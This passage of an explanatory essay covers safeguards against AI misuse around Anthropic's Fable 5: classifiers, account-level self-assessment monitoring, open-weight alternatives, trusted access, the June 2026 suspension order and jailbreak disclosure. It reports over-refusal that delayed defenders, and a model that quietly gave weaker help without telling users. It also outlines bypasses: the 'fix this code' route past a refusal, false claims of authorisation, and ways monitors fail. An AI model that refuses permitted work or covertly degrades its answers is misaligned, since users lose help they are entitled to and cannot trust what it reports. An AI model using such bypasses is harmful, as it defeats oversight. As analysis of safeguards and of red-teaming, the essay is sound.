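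Classifiers are also poorly suited to detecting fraud, because requests for help with it look like everyday writing. Anthropic excludes fraud and scams that don't involve malware from Fable's cyber classifiers, along with stealing cryptocurrency wallets and evading website bot checks. Other classifiers cover some of these activities, and Anthropic doesn't consider all of them harmful. The cyber classifiers focus on activities that help attackers far more than defenders, such as creating ransomware and hidden control channels.

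Biology gets the strictest treatment because a single success could be catastrophic and because, by Anthropic's assessment, the model could give a malicious user significant help that isn't available elsewhere. Dangerous biological knowledge is also hard to separate from medicine. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

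Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with filters that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker Claude model. This annoyed users, and Understanding AI wrote in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* that the filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. Anthropic argued that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

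In August Anthropic rewrote the constitution, with advice from outside experts, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Afterward, biology questions went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Patients and students benefited most, because Anthropic still sent professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

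Anthropic based the broad launch on tests of what the model could do, and made the August change because of the burden on honest users. Neither was a response to a known biological attack. Fear of misuse and complaints about over-refusal can change what a classifier blocks as much as any jailbreak can.

### Looking for patterns across an account

Criminals' influence is clearest in the monitoring done after a model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., October 2026) introduced a method that Anthropic had been using since June. It cites the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, and the spread of similar attacks to criminals and activists, as reasons monitoring has to improve along with the models.

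After each reply, the system adds a short hidden instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and the reasons for its assessment. This takes little extra computing because the model already has the conversation in memory. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the extra computing at less than 2% of that needed to answer.

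On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures leave out harm that both systems missed. Larger models did much better than small ones, with the smallest model tested catching about 16% and the largest 96% at the same false-positive rate, according to 凤凰网. When Anthropic removed all the fraud examples from the training data, the model still caught more than 80% of fraud.

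Because most conversations are harmless, even a 1% false-positive rate can produce far more false flags than correct ones. Suppose that 1,000 of every million conversations are harmful. Self-assessment would flag about 780 of those and almost 10,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. A company that banned people after a single flag would mostly ban honest customers.

Counting flags by account makes it much easier to tell innocent customers from harmful ones. An innocent customer with 20 conversations in a day, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, would get three or more flags on about one day in a thousand. Someone whose 20 conversations were all harmful would almost certainly get far more than three. Real flags aren't independent, since an emergency doctor or a crime novelist may trigger the same false flag every day, which is a good reason to have people make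 the final decision. Anthropic groups the flags by organisation each night and sends repeat cases to its investigators.

This method has exposed misuse that other tools missed. 凤凰网 reports that one business customer's account produced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, investigators used the same method to find a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

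Self-assessment would be a poor way to block requests immediately. In tests, it only reduced attackers' success from 79% to 54%, because blocked attackers can see which message caused the block and try different wording. Attackers don't know they have been noticed when the flag is silent.

The method may also share the weaknesses of the assessing model. A story that persuades Claude to help could also persuade it afterwards that nothing was wrong. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, released alongside Fable 5.1, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did, and most of the attackers in Cisco Talos's logs got help by making such claims. Repetition across an account can still expose someone whose individual excuses are all plausible.

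#### Data, bans and sharing

Monitoring of this kind conflicts with privacy, since many businesses want an AI company to keep none of their data. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all customers' traffic, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a new system that combines automated monitoring with no data retention by Anthropic, storing the records in cloud systems that the customer controls. Anthropic planned to introduce it in stages from late 2026 and meanwhile let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without retention. Until those customers have the new system, investigators will have little or no stored traffic to review if one of these customers' accounts is misused.

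When investigators confirm a case, they ban the accounts. Anthropic sometimes also adds classifiers, as it did after the Chinese espionage campaign, or alerts other AI companies, as it did with the dating apps. After the Fable suspension, it made firmer promises to the US government. It agreed to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, show them its threat reports before publication, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response.

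Companies tend to limit a model's release before any crime occurs. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations because in testing the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Before releasing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help spammers. The company built new detection methods and gave itself the option of switching the tool off for suspicious accounts.

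### Where a blocked offender can go

An offender who meets a refusal can try another model. Criminologists call this displacement. In the attackers' logs, for example, the Spanish-speaking operator switched to an uncensored model and carried on. A guardrail can still help in such cases, because the second model may be worse or harder to use. The greater that difference, the more the guardrail has achieved.

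Open-weight models are the obvious alternative for people blocked by guardrails. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, largely attempted its hacking tasks without AISI needing to remove their refusal training. DeepSeek occasionally refused, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI.

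AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, and on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released about four months before it, and on the network it matched those released almost seven months before it. In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, independently found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

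Moving to an open model doesn't necessarily cost more. At the prices their makers advertised, a long run on the network cost about $85 with either of the Claude models AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made less progress. An offender without a powerful computer can rent one or pay a company that hosts the model.

The newest estimate, from October 2026, is by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its *Open-weight models* page put the cyber abilities of the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 (the successor to GLM-5.2), six to seven months behind those of the leading closed models. This doesn't show that the gap had widened since July, because Epoch and AISI used different tests. In May, Epoch had found an average gap of about four months across all abilities.

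Fable 5 was released in June 2026. If open models stay six to seven months behind closed ones, then in December 2026 or January 2027 people will be able to download hacking abilities like those that Anthropic's classifiers were built to keep from the public. AISI warns against relying on this kind of projection. The open models it tested had caught up with closed models from before April 2026. That month, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had measured, and open models may take longer to match those.

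The gap could also close faster if developers of open models learn from guarded ones. Staff at Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, tried to train a model on Fable's cybersecurity answers. Z.ai also makes GLM-5.3, though nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 benefited. A classifier that stops this kind of copying protects the guarded model's lead as well as the public, and that lead determines how long the other guardrails remain useful.

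The gap gives defenders what AISI calls "preparation time", but fixes still have to reach users. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received them. Fable's classifiers block this kind of exploit writing, but an attacker could get it from a model that anyone can download.

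Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that restricting access to closed models can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people. He is right about abilities that open models already have. Anthropic made much the same point when it showed that weaker models could do everything the Amazon bypass had exposed. For the newest abilities, a delay of several months is worth having if defenders use it, but a company has to keep building new protection for each stronger model to get that benefit.

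The delay helps much less against fraud. A romance scammer doesn't need this year's best model, so a six-month-old one without guardrails works nearly as well. For biological weapons, even a few months could matter a great deal, but AISI's and Epoch's estimates cover only hacking, and AISI cautions against applying its figures to anything else.

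## How companies and the law sort one user from another

Suppose three people ask a chatbot to look for weaknesses in a web server and write a script proving they are real. One runs the server, one plans to rob its owner, and one is curious after watching a film about hackers. A guardrail that checks only the request has to treat all three alike. To tell them apart, a company needs information about the user that isn't in the request. Companies have tried identity checks and lists of approved partners, and in June 2026 the US government briefly made one company sort its users by nationality.

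### Why the mix of users matters

The value of a filter depends heavily on who is using the product. If a million requests go through a filter that catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, the share of flagged requests that are malicious depends on how many of the million were malicious to begin with.

| Malicious requests | Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
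|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 of 100 | About 5,000 | About 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 of 10,000 | 4,950 | About 67% |

The filter blocks nearly the same number of honest requests in both rows, but a hundred times as many malicious ones in the second. It blocks about 50 honest requests for every malicious one in the first row, and one honest request for every two malicious ones in the second.

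Refusing 50 other customers to stop one malicious request is justified if that request would have helped somebody make a weapon, but not if it would have produced one more scam email. On a general-purpose chatbot, where misuse is rare, a flag should therefore usually lead to a mild response such as a second check or an answer from a weaker model, and the company should block outright only on the most dangerous subjects. Blocking at the first flag is much easier to defend on a service that attracts many criminals.

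These figures are per request, but people send many requests. A programmer who sends 200 harmless requests a day would trigger this filter about once a day. An attacker who tries 100 versions of a request, each with a 1% chance of getting through, would have a 63% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. Real attempts aren't, so the true chance could be lower or higher. Still, if the filter doesn't use account history, persistent people can make many attempts without consequences.

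The 0.5% figure is also an average over all harmless requests, most of which look nothing like an attack. When a defender and an attacker use identical words, the filter flags both equally often. If one in a hundred people asking for a simulated attack is malicious, blocking every such request turns away 99 honest people to stop one malicious person. Further training on the wording can't improve that ratio.

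Identity checks raise the share of flags that are correct because they change the mix of users being filtered. In the second row of the table, if 80% of the honest users prove their identity and move to a separate service, the same filter wrongly flags 990 requests instead of 4,950, and the share of correct flags rises from 67% to 91%. The remaining users are more likely to be dishonest, although most are still honest.

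### What over-refusal costs defenders

Cisco Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the harm that model refusals do to defenders. Its main example is a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The company's main cloud-based model refused to analyse forensic data from the break-in, which delayed the response. Attackers with uncensored models don't have this problem. Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse requests and to keep an unrestricted model on their own machines as a fallback. It also warns that a change in a supplier's policy can disrupt a team's work overnight.

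Talos doesn't quantify the delay, and its parent company sells security products, so the case shows that the problem exists but not how large it is. The case also seems at odds with Talos's other finding, that attackers usually got help just by claiming to have permission. Both could be true if guardrails react more to alarming material than to suspicious users. Evidence from a break-in is full of the intruder's commands, and a classifier may have trouble distinguishing a defender studying an attack from someone carrying one out.

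Anthropic at least intends to allow this kind of work. Its list for Fable 5 classes incident response, log analysis and taking malware apart to see how it works as benign, so any block would be a mistake caused by the safety margin. But Fable 5 blocks bug bounty work and penetration testing, so the apparently legitimate Bugcrowd researcher in Talos's logs would have needed a different model.

Anthropic's July rules let Fable help find a software flaw only if other widely available models could also find it. This follows from the idea of uplift, but defenders lose the most valuable help, because the hardest flaws are the ones their other tools miss. The help Fable can give also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

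Users object even more to hidden guardrails. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had the model give weaker help with some AI research without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the rule, and Fable now either refuses the request or passes it to a weaker model, notifying the user in both cases.

### Letting known defenders through

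Companies mainly sort users through trusted access, which gives looser guardrails to people whose identity or purpose the company has checked. Anthropic said it would block high-risk security work on Fable until it could limit access to "known good actors". Requirements vary between programmes.

Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which opened in February 2026, individuals can verify their identity, and a company can apply on behalf of its security team. In return, OpenAI's safeguards interrupt their defensive work less often. Users still may not deploy malware or test systems without the owner's permission, and those who need the most permissive models have to apply separately.

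Anthropic was more selective with Mythos 5, which it at first gave only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The programme includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic checks an organisation's purpose as well as its identity, and partners can use the model for work that Fable's classifiers block.

Neither kind of check shows whether a particular job is authorised. A verified tester can still use the model on a server whose owner never agreed to a test. The main benefit is that the company knows whose account was used, which deters people with a reputation to lose and gives the police a lead.

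Biology users are harder to sort. When Anthropic introduced its biological-weapons classifiers in 2025, it allowed exemptions for vetted customers with legitimate dual-use work. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-Rosalind, a life-science research model that it offered from April 2026 only to approved organisations in the United States. An employer's name is good evidence that someone is a scientist, but all five of the worrying biology cases in Anthropic's September report involved working scientists, and a credential check would probably have let most of them through. Such checks keep out malicious novices, whom the classifiers already hinder most, but do much less to stop a state programme that employs virologists.

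#### Gatekeeping

Verified-access programmes favour people with employers. An inventory worker at a weed farm, whom Inie and colleagues interviewed, would have trouble qualifying as a security professional, and so would a student or a freelance bug hunter in a country the company doesn't serve. Hobbyists who only want to see what a model will do have no purpose to verify. If companies rely on these programmes to test their strongest models, they will miss some of the odd and inventive attacks that outsiders devise.

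Governments can also influence who counts as trusted. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to US officials before its launch and, at their request, began with a small group of trusted partners. In a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI said it had told the government who was taking part. Officials may have good reasons to want such a list, but a researcher whose work criticises the government could reasonably hesitate to be on it.

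#### Stolen and resold accounts

An account check also depends on the security of the account. One Russian-speaking criminal said he had bought a grey-market key to Claude from a reseller on Telegram for $4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*. The low price suggests that tying a key to an ordinary customer does little to stop others from using it. A key with looser guardrails would be worth much more to a thief, and whoever used it would be trusted as if they were its owner.

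Checking identity only at sign-up does not protect against an account being stolen later, so a company also has to keep watching for changes in how the account is used. This is easier with trusted customers than with the public, because there are fewer of them and they have told the company what work they plan to do.

### Sorting by nationality

The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 used a much cruder test, nationality, which is a poor guide to intent. The ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. It would have denied the model to a hospital's security team in Canada but not to an American extortionist.

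A phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, seems to have prompted the order. According to AI Central's *Investor and Informant*, he called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials on the evening of 11 June to pass on what Amazon's researchers had found. At least five other companies contacted officials that day or the next. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

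The only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report is Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped create the first bug bounty programmes. According to her account, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable to review it for security issues. Fable refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", which it did, and they took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

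One of those scripts may be the exploit demonstration that Anthropic described, because people often test a security repair by launching the attack and checking that it fails. This makes the script a clear example of dual use.

Moussouris says there was no jailbreak, while Anthropic treated the method as a minor bypass that reached only the edge of what Fable should refuse. Their disagreement is partly about the word "jailbreak". Anthropic lists fixing known flaws as benign, so Fable's first answer was mostly what Anthropic intended. The test scripts were closer to the boundary, probably inside the safety margin.

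Techzine's *'Fix this code'* reports that more than a hundred security leaders, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. She argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, who could use open-weight and Chinese models it didn't cover. The blogger thezvi, in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, thought the government's reasons flimsy and quoted Ball calling the order "simply cartoonish". But he accepted that a government needs the power to take a model offline quickly when it has a good reason.

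Officials did have some grounds for alarm. Within two days, several companies, including Anthropic's largest investor, had called them about a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Acting on a false alarm would have meant losing a few weeks of access, while a real universal jailbreak could have done far more damage. But they could have checked before acting, since by Anthropic's account the US government had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had looser guardrails, so a way around Fable's guardrails gave them nothing new.

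AI Central points out that Amazon had invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic, rents it computers and sells rival models. The shutdown hurt Amazon's investment but may have helped its other products, and these mixed interests don't show that Amazon acted in bad faith. Rivals outside the United States benefited more visibly. Within a day, Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 and presented the order as proof that foreign customers couldn't rely on American models.

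On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* describes them as organisations the government deemed trustworthy. Four days later the government lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

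Anthropic responded by asking for strong rules that apply equally to every leading developer. A Senate draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would let the government ask a court to block models that break the rules, and would require companies to manage cyber, biological-weapons and loss-of-control risks in advance. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) reports that the bill had stalled by late July. Anthropic wanted public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. Some congressional staff thought Anthropic's approach would burden start-ups with paperwork while leaving the department without current information.

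A court would at least have asked for evidence, and a judge who had to read Amazon's report might have reached Moussouris's conclusion within days. But a real emergency may not allow time for a hearing.

### What independent testers risk

Someone who jailbreaks a model without the company's permission usually breaks its terms of service. The most likely penalty is losing the account, and researchers risk it too, because the company's monitoring can't easily tell them from attackers. This is a nuisance for a hobbyist, but an academic halfway through a study can lose the work, and perhaps access to the company's other products.

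Prosecution is much less likely. The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court limited one of its main offences to people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them. Using your own account to persuade a chatbot to break its rules is therefore probably not a crime under that law, although the Court left open some questions about contractual limits. Since 2022, the Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone testing whether a model gives racist answers, because such answers are not obviously a security flaw.

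Copyright law adds another doubt. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to break the technical locks on copyrighted works, and every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions. Researchers asked for one that would cover testing generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian refused in October 2024, after the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. That conclusion suggests that much jailbreaking doesn't break the copyright rule, but companies can still ban researchers' accounts. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

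#### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues addressed both risks in March 2024 with *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test a system in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend those people's accounts. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

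Lawyers can write the legal promise in a paragraph, but the technical promise is harder to carry out because a criminal can call himself a researcher. Longpre's team suggested that companies let independent bodies, such as universities, approve researchers in advance, or give suspended users a transparent way to appeal. Approval by outsiders would also stop companies from choosing only friendly testers. Appeals are probably more practical for hobbyists, because only a small number of banned users would have to prove their case, and the company would already have a record of what they did.

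Companies have moved further on the legal promise. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to some research on model safety, though the scope remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard promise for good-faith AI research. Clients that choose to adopt it agree not to take legal action over such testing and to waive terms that would forbid it. X, by contrast, made jailbreaking a breach of its terms that month.

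Lawmakers have done more for people who test ordinary software. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to protect good-faith security researchers who meet certain conditions, and the British government said the same month that it was considering a legal defence for them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among 42 countries on exports of sensitive technology, has for years contained a comparable protection, which Moussouris helped negotiate. According to Techzine, it lets researchers share information about software flaws across borders without criminal liability. None of these measures requires an AI company to restore a banned account.

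### Publish, report, sign or keep quiet

Security researchers long ago settled on a compromise for flaws in ordinary software, in which they tell the maker, wait for a fix, and then publish. This works less well for jailbreaks, because a developer often can't fix one completely and may not agree that it is a flaw.

Pliny the Liberator usually publishes his methods at once. He began doing so after several companies had ignored his private warnings, according to TIME's reporting as summarised in Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026). Companies respond quickly when he publishes. Soon after Fable 5's launch, he announced that he had got past its safeguards and posted screenshots, and Anthropic publicly disputed the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable and that the rest contained only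 public information. In its view, he had prompted the model past its own refusals but hadn't defeated the separate classifiers that guard the most dangerous subjects.

A jailbreak usually means talking a model out of its refusals. Anthropic was using a stricter test, in which a jailbreak has to give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. This test is better for judging danger, but it also lets a company answer nearly any public demonstration by saying that the result wasn't harmful enough. Outsiders can judge whether the company is right only if they see the full answers, which a responsible person wouldn't post if they were dangerous.

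Reporting privately avoids that problem when the company replies, though at least one researcher who reported ways round Claude's protections in July says Anthropic doesn't answer. Anthropic's published draft severity scale may discourage private reports a little more. One of its measures is how easily an attacker could obtain a method, and it gives the highest score to a method that is already public and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. This is a sensible measure of danger, but the score also affects how fast Anthropic acts, so a researcher who stays quiet can expect a slower response than one who posts on X. Anthropic could correct this by using its discretion to raise scores.

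Under a confidentiality agreement, such as the one in OpenAI's biology bounty, a tester gets money and a guarantee that the company will read their findings, but can't warn the public if the company does nothing.

Criminals and some Discord groups hold on to jailbreaks to keep them working, while bounty operators collect them to get weaknesses fixed. 0DIN said it had 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 when access ended, compared with 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The drop is encouraging, but the suspension cut 0DIN's testing short, so 11 is a minimum. Those 11 also don't contradict Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, since each could have bypassed only a small part of the safeguards.

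### The jailbreak that Pliny withheld

In July 2026 Pliny, who usually releases his jailbreaks, said that he had a universal one but would not release it because he was afraid of "model bans".

The phrase fits a government withdrawing a model better than a company closing an account, and the obvious precedent, the Fable order, was a few weeks old. According to AI Central, it was the first export control aimed at a particular AI model. 0DIN had blamed Pliny's own post for the order. That is probably wrong, since Anthropic and AI Central both trace the order to Amazon's report, but Pliny had reason to think that his next post might be blamed for a similar order, or even cause one. He may also have been thinking of the limited launch of GPT-5.6, though that was a different kind of action because officials asked for it before the launch and the model later went on general release.

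Nobody is known to have confirmed that Pliny's method worked. There is no record that it was published or that any developer fixed the weakness it used, so the claim rests on his word. It was plausible, because OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6, published on 9 July, recorded that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, according to the security company Penligent. Experts could therefore still find such methods for that summer's strongest models, though AISI's success does not show whether Pliny had one.

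The two official reactions are hard to reconcile. AISI, a government institute, found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported them itself, and no order like the Fable one is known to have followed. Amazon found a much narrower bypass in Fable, and the model was unavailable for 18 days. This may be partly because AISI was testing by arrangement, which gave OpenAI a chance to respond before release, while Amazon's finding reached senior officials by telephone. The Fable case is the more worrying of the two, and it is the relevant one for independent jailbreakers because they have no arrangement with anyone.

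Withholding the method was considerate because it protected other users from losing the model. But it also left the developer unable to fix the weakness, and anyone else who found the method could keep using it. A private report would once have easily avoided this tradeoff. After the Fable order, however, Anthropic promised to quickly notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, so a private report to Anthropic could now reach the officials whose reaction Pliny feared.
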